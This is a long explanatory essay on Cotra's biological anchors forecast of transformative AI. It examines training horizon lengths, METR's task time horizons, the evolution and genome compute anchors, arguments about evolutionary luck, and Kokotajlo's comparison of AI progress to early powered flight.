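Cotra thought it likely that models trained on short tasks could take over, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of the work people are paid for. In customer service, for example, a developer could train a model on general text, refine it on transcripts of calls, and then reward it for replies that customers rate highly. The model would get feedback at every word on much of what it has to learn, such as producing sensible English. But automating or speeding up 5% of labour would be far from transformative, so the dispute is about work that seems to need feedback over months.

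Researchers might avoid the wait by training a model to imitate experts, or by rewarding it for actions that experienced people expect to produce good results later. Cotra compares this with raising children, who brush their teeth for an adult's approval today and benefit years later. The saving is larger if predicting human approval is easier to learn than the work itself. A modest number of human judgements could then train a small model that gives feedback to a large one.

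Long decisions can also consist of short steps of reasoning. Someone who sells a company can explain the choice as a series of judgements about the offer, the value of the business and its prospects for growth. Researchers could train a model to take such steps, let it combine many of them to reach a decision, and then train it to produce the same decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in roughly this way, by searching through possible moves and then learning to imitate the results.

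A model may also carry a skill over from short problems to long ones. Cotra expects that a large enough model trained on sums of increasing size would learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to numbers of any length. Some long-term skills may also be simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI Five used a horizon of about two minutes, although a game of Dota 2 lasts about twenty. Its skill in fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy over the whole game.

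*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* leans towards shorter horizons for similar reasons. Someone learning to run a company probably gets much of the relevant feedback in far less than a year, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to turn long tasks into short training problems. The article concludes that using a task's full length in the formula will overestimate the compute, but that nobody can yet say by how much, because that would require breaking the work into parts and measuring each part's importance.

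Models can learn only so much from short tasks. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that cutting recorded experience into short segments of fixed length can make a good strategy indistinguishable from a bad one, even in simple, fully predictable problems with unlimited data. The result concerns learning from fixed records, and it doesn't show how often real work would lose essential information when cut up this way. Where it would, that information has to come from another source, such as a human judge who already knows the eventual outcome.

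### A mixture of horizons

A realistic training run would combine lessons of many lengths, and Cotra describes three views about what the average would be.

On one view, a model that learns to predict text picks up concepts that it can apply to most jobs after a little extra training, so H stays close to the length of a word or a sentence.

Another view is that some fixed share of the training tasks, perhaps 1% or 10%, must directly train long-term skills. Even if only 1% of tasks last a year each and the rest are very short, the average is almost four days, and the year-long tasks use nearly all of the training compute. Cotra initially leaned towards this view.

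The last view is that short skills carry over to longer ones, but only in part. Cotra models this with ten lesson lengths, from one second to a billion, each ten times the one before. A share q of the lessons has the shortest length, the same share of the remainder has the next length, and so on. The following formula reproduces her results, if the longest length takes whatever is left:

*average H = Σ q(1 − q)^k × 10^k (for k from 0 to 8) + (1 − q)^9 × 10^9.*

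The average is about 15 minutes when q is 0.8 and 4.4 years when q is 0.2. The requirement therefore differs by a factor of about 150,000, although both cases describe a model that learns mostly from shorter lessons and carries some of the skill over.

The average depends heavily on very rare lessons. At a q of 0.8, only one lesson in two million lasts a billion seconds, but these lessons contribute more than half of the average. Because each step up makes lessons ten times longer, longer lessons contribute less than shorter ones only if q exceeds 0.9. Nobody has measured q for transformative work. Cotra was very uncertain which of the three views is right. She found that different intuitions about this question explained much of the disagreement over when transformative AI would arrive among the people she talked to.

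### How developers trained models after 2020

Developers have mostly followed the short-horizon route by pretraining language models on next-word prediction, which gives feedback at every token. In 2025, AI Futures Project guessed that training might be 90% next-word prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. If these are shares of the number of training tasks, and each task in the last 1% takes an hour, the average horizon is around 40 seconds, near the middle of Cotra's short category. If each takes a week, the average is over an hour and a half, in the medium category, so the guess is too rough to show which category applies.

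Since 2024, developers have also relied more on reinforcement learning that rewards a model for the final result of a long chain of reasoning or actions. This fits Cotra's suggestion to build long decisions from short steps. She expected tactics like these to need a lot of infrastructure and know-how, and thought they were more likely to bring horizons down to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

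But this kind of training also has a longer horizon than next-word prediction. A subjective second of text is three or four words, so a chain of 3,500 words with one grade at the end lasts about 1,000 subjective seconds, which is the boundary between Cotra's short and medium categories. Noisy grades would lengthen the effective horizon further. So training with delayed feedback has become practical where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. We can infer less from this about work such as management, where checking the answer may take months.

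The need for rapid learning was Cotra's main reason to expect long horizons, but GPT-3 could already do something like it. Given a few examples of a new task in its input, it could often continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. This ability, called in-context learning, emerged from training on next-word prediction alone, which supports the idea that short training tasks can teach broader skills. Cotra cautioned in 2020 that the tasks GPT-3 did this way hadn't required it to learn anything a typical person would have needed to learn. People could already do them from the description, mostly in under a minute.

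### METR's task time horizons

The most widely discussed evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It gives models tasks, mostly in software and research, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's task time horizon. In a January article, METR (2026) estimates that horizons double every six to seven months over the long run, and reports that they had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its original paper.

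This measure is different from effective horizon length, though commentators often merge the two. A task time horizon describes what a trained model can do, measured in a skilled person's working time, while effective horizon length describes a training problem, measured in the model's subjective seconds. For example, a model can get feedback after every word during training and later complete a task that would take an engineer several hours.

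*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* merges the length of training tasks with the length of tasks a model can complete when it argues that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor. It argues that models could already do most tasks that take a person seconds, had reached tasks lasting hours, and in 2026 were close to tasks lasting a full day, yet still weren't as capable as people in general. But the short-horizon anchor is a claim about a model trained with about 1e31 FLOP, using 2020 algorithms, on feedback that typically takes half a minute. The largest runs of 2025 used about 5e26 FLOP, which is far short of that even with generous allowances for better algorithms. If training mostly on short feedback has produced models that can finish tasks lasting hours, that is evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

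The two quantities may still be connected. AI Futures Project uses Cotra's concept to explain why models struggle with long tasks, although it notes that it defines a horizon differently. In METR's tests, people usually did better on hard tasks when they had more time, while models' performance levelled off on tasks beyond their horizon. The article attributes this to models getting billions of short training tasks and very few long ones, whereas people have practised long projects all their lives and inherited the results of evolution. Companies can't easily make up the difference, because a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours to play.

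On this account, task time horizons grow because developers add longer training tasks, make learning more efficient and spend more compute on pretraining. All three have happened at once, so METR's trend can't show which matters most. METR's original paper, which AI Futures Project quotes, suggested that reinforcement learning on final results could explain the faster growth since 2024, but that this might be a one-time gain from the easiest improvements. If longer training tasks caused most of the growth, that would support the medium-horizon anchor, whereas better pretraining would support the short-horizon one.

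The measurements are imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The article's author had no idea whether the true figure was closer to 3.5 hours or 6.5. The original paper used only about 170 tasks. Few were longer than two hours, and the lengths of most of the long ones were estimated rather than measured. In an analysis published in March, METR (2026) tried other reasonable ways to fit the data, most of which lowered the recent 50% horizons, though generally not beyond the very wide error bars.

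*How to game the METR plot* argues that the curve, in which success falls steadily as tasks get longer, fits well only for tasks of between one second and one minute. Among longer tasks, which matter most for recent models, length appears to explain little of the variation in success, so it is risky to read a horizon of several hours as a sharp limit. The objection weakens the long-run trend less, because horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude and METR argues that errors in individual measurements barely affect the slope.

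Horizons also vary by subject. METR found similar results in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. For making coffee in the real world, it puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes. Even in software, a company can't hand over every five-hour task to a model with a five-hour horizon, because a 50% success rate is too low for much of that work. METR's tests also consist largely of tasks that a computer can grade, and developers train models extensively on such tasks, so the results may overstate how well models do elsewhere.

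Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and require no prior knowledge of a particular codebase, and none involves repeated exchanges with a person. A new employee often needs about a month to learn how a company works before becoming useful. A model could reach a very long time horizon on METR's tests without having to learn an unfamiliar job in this way, and Cotra thought the ability to do so might require long-horizon training.

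## The evolution and genome anchors

The long-horizon anchor uses natural selection only to set the length of each training task. The evolution anchor uses the total amount of computation in natural selection, and its median of 1e41 FLOP is the highest of the six anchors. The genome anchor adds a limit on how much information must be learned in training.

### Adding up the nervous systems

The evolution anchor assumes that human training methods are about as efficient as natural selection. On this view, the algorithms of 2020 save almost nothing compared with simulating selection from scratch, starting from a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. Cotra estimates the total computation of animal nervous systems up to modern humans by multiplying three quantities:

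- Nearly all animals have neurons, so neurons probably appeared when animals split off from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 1e16 seconds.
- Between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes, a group of tiny worms, are alive at any time. Cotra uses 1e21.
- The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses. At about one operation per synapse per second, a worm performs around 1e4 FLOP/s.

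*1e16 seconds × 1e21 worms × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP.*

(*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 1e45 for this anchor, but Cotra's report has 1e41.)

Small animals account for most of the sum because there are so many of them. Seven billion human brains at 1e15 FLOP/s each perform 7e24 FLOP/s in total, close to the nematodes' 1e25, but the human population became this large only recently. Before farming, fewer than ten million people were alive at once, according to *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), an article on what AI forecasters can learn from evolution. Those people's brains performed about 1e22 FLOP/s in total, a thousandth of the nematodes' figure. Nematode numbers have probably stayed much the same throughout, so Cotra treats the average ancestor as a nematode.

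Shulman and Bostrom make a similar estimate by counting neurons, and in their version insects matter most. If each of the world's 1e19 insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, they would have 1e24 neurons in total, and the article adds a factor of ten for all other animals. A computer that replayed a billion years of this activity in one year would need to run at 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s, depending on how much detail it simulated in each neuron, for a total of 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP. The lower end looks like a mistake, since the least demanding neuron model they mention takes about 1 FLOP/s, which would give 3e41 FLOP. Either way, Cotra's figure is towards the bottom of the range.

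Someone who reran evolution wouldn't know in advance which branch would lead to intelligence, so they would have to simulate many branches besides the human one. This is a reason to count nematodes, even though today's nematodes are not human ancestors. Humans and nematodes last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, so the worms were on a separate branch for most of the period in Cotra's sum. If only the human line counted, and it had always performed as much computation as those ten million early humans, the total would fall to 1e38.

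### The case for an upper bound

Evolution produced human intelligence, which is a reason to think that 1e41 FLOP would be enough. Cotra puts the chance that the methods of 2020 would need more at only 10%. She could see someone putting it at 25%, but not at 50%.

One of her reasons is that trained networks could already do some of what evolution had selected animals to do, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Another is that such a large training run could produce a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020, trained on far more data than expected from existing trends. She thinks even experts would struggle to justify confidence that a run like this would fail, since few have ever considered one.

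In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), Ahuja and Schmidt reviewed the objections and estimated how far each would move the figure. They worked on it part-time for two months and describe it as a draft. They distinguish how much computation evolution performed from how much people would need to get the same result with a simulation, which many critics fail to do. Cotra estimated the computation in animals' nervous systems at 1e41. This is an upper bound on the training requirement only if a simulation could get the same result with no more computation than that.

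### The world outside the neurons

A computer that replays evolution has to simulate what animals see, touch and eat as well as their brains, but Cotra's sum leaves out these surroundings. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised this objection in 2022, and Ahuja and Schmidt estimated the compute for two of his examples. The hardware recommended for the video game *Minecraft* runs at about 5e11 FLOP/s, and one detailed simulation of the Earth's atmosphere ran on a machine capable of about 4e13. Running these machines for a billion years would take 5e27 and 4e29 FLOP, which is at most a few trillionths of Cotra's total of 1e41.

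This makes the computation for the environment look negligible, but only because it counts a single copy of each program. If every one of the 1e21 worms needed its own copy of *Minecraft*, the surroundings would take fifty million times as much computation as the worms' brains, and the anchor would rise to about 5e48 FLOP. A shared world would take much less. If it got as much computation as the brains, spread evenly over the Earth's surface, each patch of ten metres by ten would get about 2e12 FLOP/s, or four times the *Minecraft* figure, to be shared by some 200 million worms. The computation needed depends on how detailed a worm's surroundings must be, which nobody knows. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world that could produce intelligence, and gave up.

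At the other extreme, a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom:

*1e10 people × 1e28 atoms each × 1e6 for other life and the environment × 1e16 seconds = 1e60 FLOP.*

This assumes that simulating an atom for one second takes one operation, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is far too low. They also find the factor of a million arbitrary.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that evolving intelligence would require such a realistic environment. Natural selection had the physical world to work with, but programmers could build a simpler one that rewards abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. They could also test a creature's abilities without simulating its whole life. This is plausible, and if it is right, simulating the environment may take little compute. But the upper bound was appealing because it seemed to rely on what evolution is known to have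 achieved, and this argument relies on a guess about what a simpler process could achieve.

Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, raises a different objection, that simulated selection can find only the kinds of brain its programmers have allowed for. Real brains send signals backwards as well as forwards, rewire themselves during life, and change from one moment to the next by more complicated rules than the networks of 2020. If the programmers leave out a feature that intelligence depends on, no amount of computation will make up for it. Lin suggests estimating how many designs evolution had to choose from and how much computation it would take to search them all, but she doubts that anyone can yet define the set of possible designs. Ahuja and Schmidt couldn't quantify this objection.

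### What if Earth was lucky?

If intelligent life evolved on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life, the creatures on that planet would still look back and see that evolution had succeeded, just as people on Earth do. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution's success here doesn't by itself show that success was likely. This is an observation selection effect, because the planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence have nobody to observe the failure. If Earth was extremely lucky, 1e41 FLOP is the compute used by one lucky attempt, and a simulation of the same size would almost certainly fail.

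How far this undermines the anchor depends partly on how people should reason from their own existence, which is unsettled. Shulman and Bostrom consider two principles.

Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. There should be vastly more such observers if intelligence evolves easily, so the assumption almost rules out the possibility that intelligence was extremely unlikely to evolve. This preserves the evolutionary argument, but the same reasoning has consequences that many people reject. For example, anyone who assigns even a small probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like them must be certain that they live in one.

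Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers of their kind. All evolved observers come from planets where evolution succeeded, so they can't infer from its success how likely it was. They can still learn from things that weren't necessary for them to exist. Suppose animals that navigate by echo live either on every planet with observers or on only 1% of them. Finding bats on Earth multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis over the second by 100, because humans could have existed without bats.

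Intelligent animals outside the human line provide evidence of this kind. Octopuses evolved large brains, memory and tool use independently of humans, starting from a wormlike ancestor with a very primitive nervous system. Crows last shared an ancestor with humans about 300 million years ago, and elephants about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Such convergent evolution, in which different lineages arrive at similar abilities, suggests that getting from the first simple nervous systems to a fairly clever animal didn't take extraordinary luck.

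Slides by Shulman on the same subject set out what the animals leave open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, but there are two ways in which it could still be very hard:

- The common ancestor may have had an unusual kind of brain that evolution could easily extend. Eyes show how such luck could stay hidden. They evolved in many lineages, but all of them use a family of proteins that the shared ancestor already had.
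- The difficult step may come between a crow or a chimpanzee and a human. No second species has taken that step on Earth, but this is weak evidence that it is hard, because humans may have pre-empted or wiped out any rivals.

Shulman and Bostrom add that an octopus's brain may work in a way that can't be scaled up to human intelligence, much as a chess program can't be adapted to do other jobs.

The timing of evolution gives some further evidence about how lucky it was. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to picking a series of locks by trial and error, with one hour to open them all. Most people fail, and we hear only about those who succeed. They spend about the same time on each hard lock, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years. The time left at the end is about as long as the time spent on each hard lock, so a long series of hard locks would leave very little.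 When humans appeared, Earth had perhaps another billion habitable years left. Hanson calculates that if evolution had needed seven hard steps, only 21% of Earth-like planets with intelligent life would have produced it this early. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps, with at most one since the human line split from the chimpanzees'. This makes a long run of lucky breaks unlikely, but the method can't show how improbable each of the few hard steps was.

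The researcher Ege Erdil tried to turn this into a correction to the anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt report that he started from a model of Hanson's in which one planet in 1e20 produces a civilisation that expands into space, after about six hard steps. The anchor should be multiplied by far less than 1e20, because one long run is more likely to succeed than many short ones of the same total length. The chance of completing n hard steps grows roughly as the length of the run to the power n, as long as that chance is small. Making success 1e20 times likelier therefore takes a run about 2,000 times as long if there are six steps, or about five million times as long if there are three.

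Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than a factor of a million, which would put the anchor between 1e41 and 1e47. He also saw a case for no correction if the abilities that matter for general intelligence evolved within the last ten million years, long after the last hard step, which occurred about 300 million years ago in his model.

### Why evolution may be a wasteful guide

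Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants, and intelligence often doesn't. Shulman and Bostrom note that a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and that learning is less useful to an animal likely to die young. Much selection also goes into other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Cotra adds that populations grew to whatever size their surroundings could support, which was probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Luck also has a large effect on which animals survive, whereas engineers could test directly for the abilities they want.

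Evolution also lacks gradient descent, the main tool of modern machine learning, which can use a single example to improve billions of parameters at once. Selection can only keep or discard whole animals. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, would cut the weight on the evolution anchor from Cotra's 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that, for all anyone knew, a better search could need 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude less compute.

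AlphaStar's training took less computation than the world's nematodes perform in a second, and GPT-4's took about two seconds' worth. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that anyone who applied the anchor literally would expect today's systems to be about as capable as a nematode. The comparison makes evolution look a little more wasteful than it was, because people designed GPT-4's network and wrote the text it learned from, so GPT-4 started with a great deal that evolution had to produce. But it still shows that evolution's computation is a very poor guide to how much computation a useful ability requires.

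Cotra agreed that people could probably improve on evolution by several orders of magnitude, but she left the centre of her estimate at 1e41. She had spent the least time on this anchor. Her sum might also be too low, since it leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and in very simple animals, simulating the DNA might take more compute than simulating the nerves. Lowering the estimate much would also have put it below the long-horizon anchor's 1e38, even though the evolution anchor is meant to describe methods less efficient than gradient descent. She calls her decision "an easy fudge", and her distribution has a long tail towards smaller requirements.

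### An estimate from sunlight

Erdil also proposed a way to put an upper bound on evolution's computation without counting animals. The Earth absorbs about 4e24 joules of sunlight a year, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information at a given temperature. At the temperature of deep space, that much sunlight could power 1e47 erasures a year. He then roughly reduced this figure because an ordinary operation erases many bits, real systems are far less efficient than the physical limit, most sunlight does nothing for evolution, and the Earth is about a hundred times hotter than deep space. This left about 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years.

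Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the energy a person uses. One version divides the brain's power consumption by its FLOP/s, and the other uses all the food a person eats. They reason that a human body does more computation per joule than the Earth does on average, so the result should still be a generous limit.

| Energy per operation taken from | Lower bound (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) | Upper bound (FLOP) |
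|---|---|---|---|
| Physical minimum | 6e35 | 6e41 | 6e46 |
| Human brain | 2e36 | 9e37 | 6e40 |
| Whole human body | 2e35 | 2e37 | 2e40 |

They suggest 2e40 as a better upper bound than 1e41. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, and the calculation is less secure than it looks. A brain that uses 20 watts to perform 1e15 FLOP/s needs 2e-14 joules per operation. At that rate, a billion years of absorbed sunlight would power 2e47 FLOP, more than a million times their upper bound for the brain method. Their figures must therefore depend mostly on further assumptions, such as that only a tiny share of the sunlight goes into computation.

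Even a reliable limit of this kind would cover only the computation that happened in nature. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so sunlight doesn't limit how much energy it would take to simulate the environment. They also question whether it makes sense to measure evolution in FLOP at all.

### The genome anchor

The human genome has three billion letters at two bits each, or about 7.5e8 bytes. Evolution searched among these compact genomes, each of which can grow a large brain, rather than among all possible brains. The genome anchor is based on the idea that engineers could do the same. Cotra keeps the model at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second but gives it only 7.5e8 parameters, 400,000 times fewer than in the neural network anchors.

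As with the long-horizon anchor, she assumes training has to produce an ability that evolution selected for over whole lifetimes. She sets the effective horizon between 1 and 32 years, with an average of about five. With the same scaling constants, her training formula gives about 2e10 lessons and 3e34 FLOP in total. Her own median is ten times lower, at 3e33, again because she combines whole distributions. This median is more than four orders of magnitude below the long-horizon anchor's, even though each lesson takes longer, because fewer parameters mean fewer lessons.

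The genome anchor also assumes a much more efficient search than evolution's. Shulman and Bostrom cite one very rough estimate that between 1e30 and 1e40 creatures have lived on Earth, which would give evolution at least 1e20 times as many trials as the anchor assumes. The anchor uses fewer trials because it applies the data requirements of gradient descent to a model the size of a genome.

Cotra sees two ways to interpret the genome anchor. Taken literally, it implies that researchers with 2020 methods could design a genome-like model within two to five years. She is very sceptical of this because each parameter would have to control millions of operations at every step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. Designing such a compact model would be closer to conventional programming and would require much more knowledge of how the brain works than building an ordinary network does.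 If such designs were easy to find, researchers would probably have used them already to save computation. Even if somebody found one, gradient descent might not work on it, and training would then need far more data than the formula assumes.

On the looser interpretation, the model is an ordinary large network, and the genome only indicates how much of its training must consist of very long tasks. Perhaps the part of intelligence that takes years to test fits in 7.5e8 parameters, and the network can learn the rest from short tasks. Cotra finds this interpretation more plausible, though she sees no strong reason to estimate that share from the genome rather than in some other way.

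Her main evidence against both interpretations is that nobody had trained a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Her estimate of $200 million for an ordinary network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain could explain that, but the genome anchor makes the training look far cheaper. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, so Cotra uses 7.5e8 parameters and assumes one lesson of an hour for each:

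*1e11 FLOP per subjective second × 3,600 seconds × 7.5e8 lessons = 2.7e23 FLOP.*

At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, that would cost $2.7 million (Cotra's text has $2.25 million). Researchers could easily have spent that much, and several had tried to train models that learn new skills, so Cotra takes their failure as substantial evidence against the anchor.

But the two estimates assume different amounts of data per parameter. Cotra's $200 million estimate uses her training formula, which gives about 20 lessons per parameter, while her genome estimate allows only one. Under the same formula, the genome version needs about 2e10 lessons and costs $77 million. Nobody had much reason to spend that on learning video games either, so the lack of such a model by 2020 is much weaker evidence than she suggests.

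Another difficulty for the anchor is that if mice and humans have genomes of the same size, the number of bytes can't explain why people learn so much more. The difference must come from what some of those bytes encode, and Cotra didn't estimate what share of the genome shapes the brain.

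## The "special sauce" question: how much of the brain's design must be found

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses "special sauce" to mean the design features, beyond size and training time, that an AI system would need to become transformative. These might include whatever makes a human brain a better learner than a mouse's. He thinks the biggest source of uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is how much special sauce it needs.

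Special sauce could include a particular wiring plan, a better learning rule than gradient descent, or a set of instincts. Kokotajlo quotes another writer's version of the question, which is easier to make precise. Can researchers start with something that takes very little information to specify, such as a network with random connections, and leave the rest to training? The writer thinks OpenAI leans towards yes, while academics with a background in neuroscience or cognitive science tend to think researchers will have to build in many of the brain's starting assumptions. Measured as information, what evolution gives a newborn has a rough ceiling of 750 megabytes, the size of the genome.

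### Shorty, Longs and the brain-and-lifetime milestone

Kokotajlo presents the disagreement as a dialogue between two invented characters. One of them, Shorty, thinks that size and training time are the "key variables", a term Kokotajlo doesn't define but uses for quantities that make a design problem easier as they grow. Shorty therefore focuses on the brain-and-lifetime milestone, when developers can afford to train a brain-sized network for a full human lifetime. In early 2021 the largest network was about a thousandth of the brain's size. Shorty expects many details to remain after the milestone, but thinks they will take only a few years to work out. Kokotajlo pointed out to a commenter that compute might grow tenfold to a thousandfold in those years, so Shorty could be right even if every attempt at the milestone itself fails.

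Carlsmith's central estimate would put the milestone at about 1e24 FLOP. But Kokotajlo deliberately leaves open how to measure size and training time, and accepts that the milestone may be further off than it seems. This caution is reasonable, but it makes Shorty's forecast harder to refute, because anyone can explain a missed date by changing how they measure size.

Longs doubts that anyone knows what the key variables are. Brains learn from less data than artificial networks, nobody knows why, and evolution took billions of generations to produce brains. Longs expects people to need an enormous search, brilliant new insights or a close imitation of the brain, in which case the date of the milestone has little bearing on the date of transformative AI. Longs is in the middle of the spectrum, while someone at the far end would think AI needs about as much special sauce as the brain contains.

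### Why a complicated brain is weak evidence

Longs begins by listing differences between brains and artificial networks, a list Kokotajlo copied from a friend's comments on his draft. Brains probably don't learn by backpropagation, the method that works out how to adjust each connection in an artificial network. Chemical processes inside neurons, and brain cells that aren't neurons, may contribute to the computation. Brains also grow new neurons and find new uses for old ones after an injury.

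Experts agree that the differences between brains and artificial networks are large. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". The computational neuroscientists in the same article don't see this as a problem, since each system can still help people understand or improve the other. That would make the comparison useful to scientists, but it doesn't show whether AI can do without the brain features that artificial networks lack.

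Kokotajlo accepts the differences and denies that they are a reason to expect transformative AI to be difficult. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution tends to produce designs that are complex, hard to understand and efficient, even where a simple and wasteful design would serve people's purposes almost as well.
2. Suppose that transformative AI needed only a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long. The human brain would look just as complicated as it does now.
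3. The brain's complexity is therefore almost no evidence that transformative AI is hard to build.
4. Anyone who cites a property of the brain as a reason to expect a long wait must show that transformative AI needs this property, and also that researchers won't find it soon after they have enough size and training time.

The step from the second claim to the third is a point about probability:

*odds that AI needs a lot of special sauce, given a complex brain = prior odds × P(complex brain if AI needs a lot) / P(complex brain if AI needs little).*

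If evolution would have made the brain complex in either case, the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, and the odds barely change. This removes an argument for long timelines without adding one for short timelines. Someone with other reasons to expect AI to need a lot of special sauce can keep that view.

The essay gives several reasons why evolution would make brains complicated anyway. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow the body down and make birth harder. A childhood ten times longer would leave more time for accidents and predators. Evolution therefore had to limit both neurons and experience, while a company can buy more chips and data. Natural selection was also already acting on millions of individuals in every generation, so it could improve the wiring without extra resources. Finally, an animal with a blank slate for a brain might grow up clever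 but have no interest in reproducing. Many human instincts may exist to direct behaviour towards reproduction, and add little to what the brain can do.

These reasons explain complexity in general better than they explain any particular property. For example, evolution would favour quick learning whether or not AI needs it, but we can't infer from this whether a slow learner could run a company. Kokotajlo agrees that an objector could make a decent case about how little data people need, if it covered both parts of the test in the fourth step.

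Shorty also has to show that size and training time are the key variables, because the forecast works only if they are. The essay doesn't defend that claim. Its author told a commenter that he thought it was probably true but was still rather uncertain.

### Engines and bird muscle

The title of the essay refers to a parallel dialogue set in the late 1800s, before anyone had built a working aeroplane. This time Longs points out that birds flap their wings, that their feathers may respond to tiny eddies in the air, and that nobody understands how they soar or steer. Shorty answers that the key variables are the engine's power and weight, and that once engines produce as much power per kilogram as bird muscle, somebody should be able to build a flying machine within a few years.

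Kokotajlo had picked power-to-weight as the key variable before he had any data. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the engine of the Wright Flyer, which made the first powered flights in 1903, and found that its power-to-weight ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines, mainly from before 1910. The ratio rose over time, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. Human muscle at its best produces only about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle, so the engines of that time may also have been the first that clearly beat a person flapping or pedalling.

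Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many early engines, though Kokotajlo thinks people would have remarked on any engine far ahead of its time. For most of the steam engines, the only weight available was that of the whole locomotive, perhaps twice that of the engine alone. The two best steam engines don't need correcting for this, so it probably makes little difference to when engines reached the threshold. The figure for bird muscle comes from a single species, but doubling or halving it would barely change the graph.

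Flight also illustrates both parts of the test for objections. Aeroplanes did not need some properties of birds, such as flapping or great energy efficiency. They did need a way to steer and stay stable, but inventors found one soon after they had good enough engines. An objector in 1895 could have made a plausible argument based on efficiency or control, but either argument would have been wrong.

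### What one invention can show

Before he saw the data, Kokotajlo had heard that the Wrights succeeded because they learned from birds and tested their designs quickly. He concludes from the graph that insight and experiment determined who would fly first, but that the decade depended on engines. The essay *brains planes blimps and algorithms*, on whether AI is more like a brain or an algorithm, is more favourable to copying nature. It describes how the brothers studied birds, developed simple models of lift, refined them in wind tunnels and built new gliders before they arrived at an aeroplane, which still had wings like a bird.

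Both accounts could be true if the study of wings takes only a few years once good engines exist. But the graph can't show this, because knowledge of wings and engines improved over the same period. A better test would be a case where engines were ready long before anyone understood wings.

Kokotajlo also argues that somebody would eventually have flown without the Wrights' insights, because an engine a hundred times more powerful for its weight allows much cruder designs. As an example, he imagined a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady. He later added a note admitting that a low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise such a craft. In a later review of the essay, he called this mistake his main regret but still endorsed the argument. More power does make up for poor wings, but his example shows that a design that looks simple can easily have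 a control problem that more power won't solve.

He counts his guess about power-to-weight as a successful prediction, and he deserves some credit for making it before he saw the figures. But the guess was easier to make in 2021 than it would have been in 1890, because he already knew what kind of machine had worked. An inventor in 1890 might have picked wing shape or steering as the variable instead.

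The analogy also compares a first flight to a transformation of the world economy. None of the Wright Flyer's flights in 1903 lasted a full minute, and aircraft took decades to become economically important. If AI follows the pattern of flight, the first crude demonstration might come soon after the milestone and the transformation much later. One critic adds that engineers have built only specialised flyers, none of which can do everything an eagle does. Kokotajlo partly answers this by arguing that transformative AI needn't match people at everything, since sufficiently powerful tools for research and development would be enough.

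He considers flight weak evidence that transformative AI will follow the milestone, and would like to see a thorough study of other attempts to design something with an obvious counterpart in nature. If flight proved typical of such attempts, he would count that as strong evidence for short timelines. He told one commenter that the essay should change the minds only of people who had relied on the brain's complexity, or who had thought the milestone so unlikely to matter that a single precedent could move them.

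### Other contests between engineers and nature

AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, compared engineering with evolution by measuring how far two animals and ten machines could fly on a given amount of energy. Some of its results, with the middle estimate wherever the researchers gave a range, are:

| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
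|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered aircraft | 111.7 | 1,490 |

The Wright Flyer was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross by the first measure and about 1,800 times less efficient by the second, which doesn't account for the weight carried. It still flew, and the Boeing 747 became very useful despite being less efficient than an albatross on both measures. This supports the claim that engineers can build something useful long before they match nature's efficiency.

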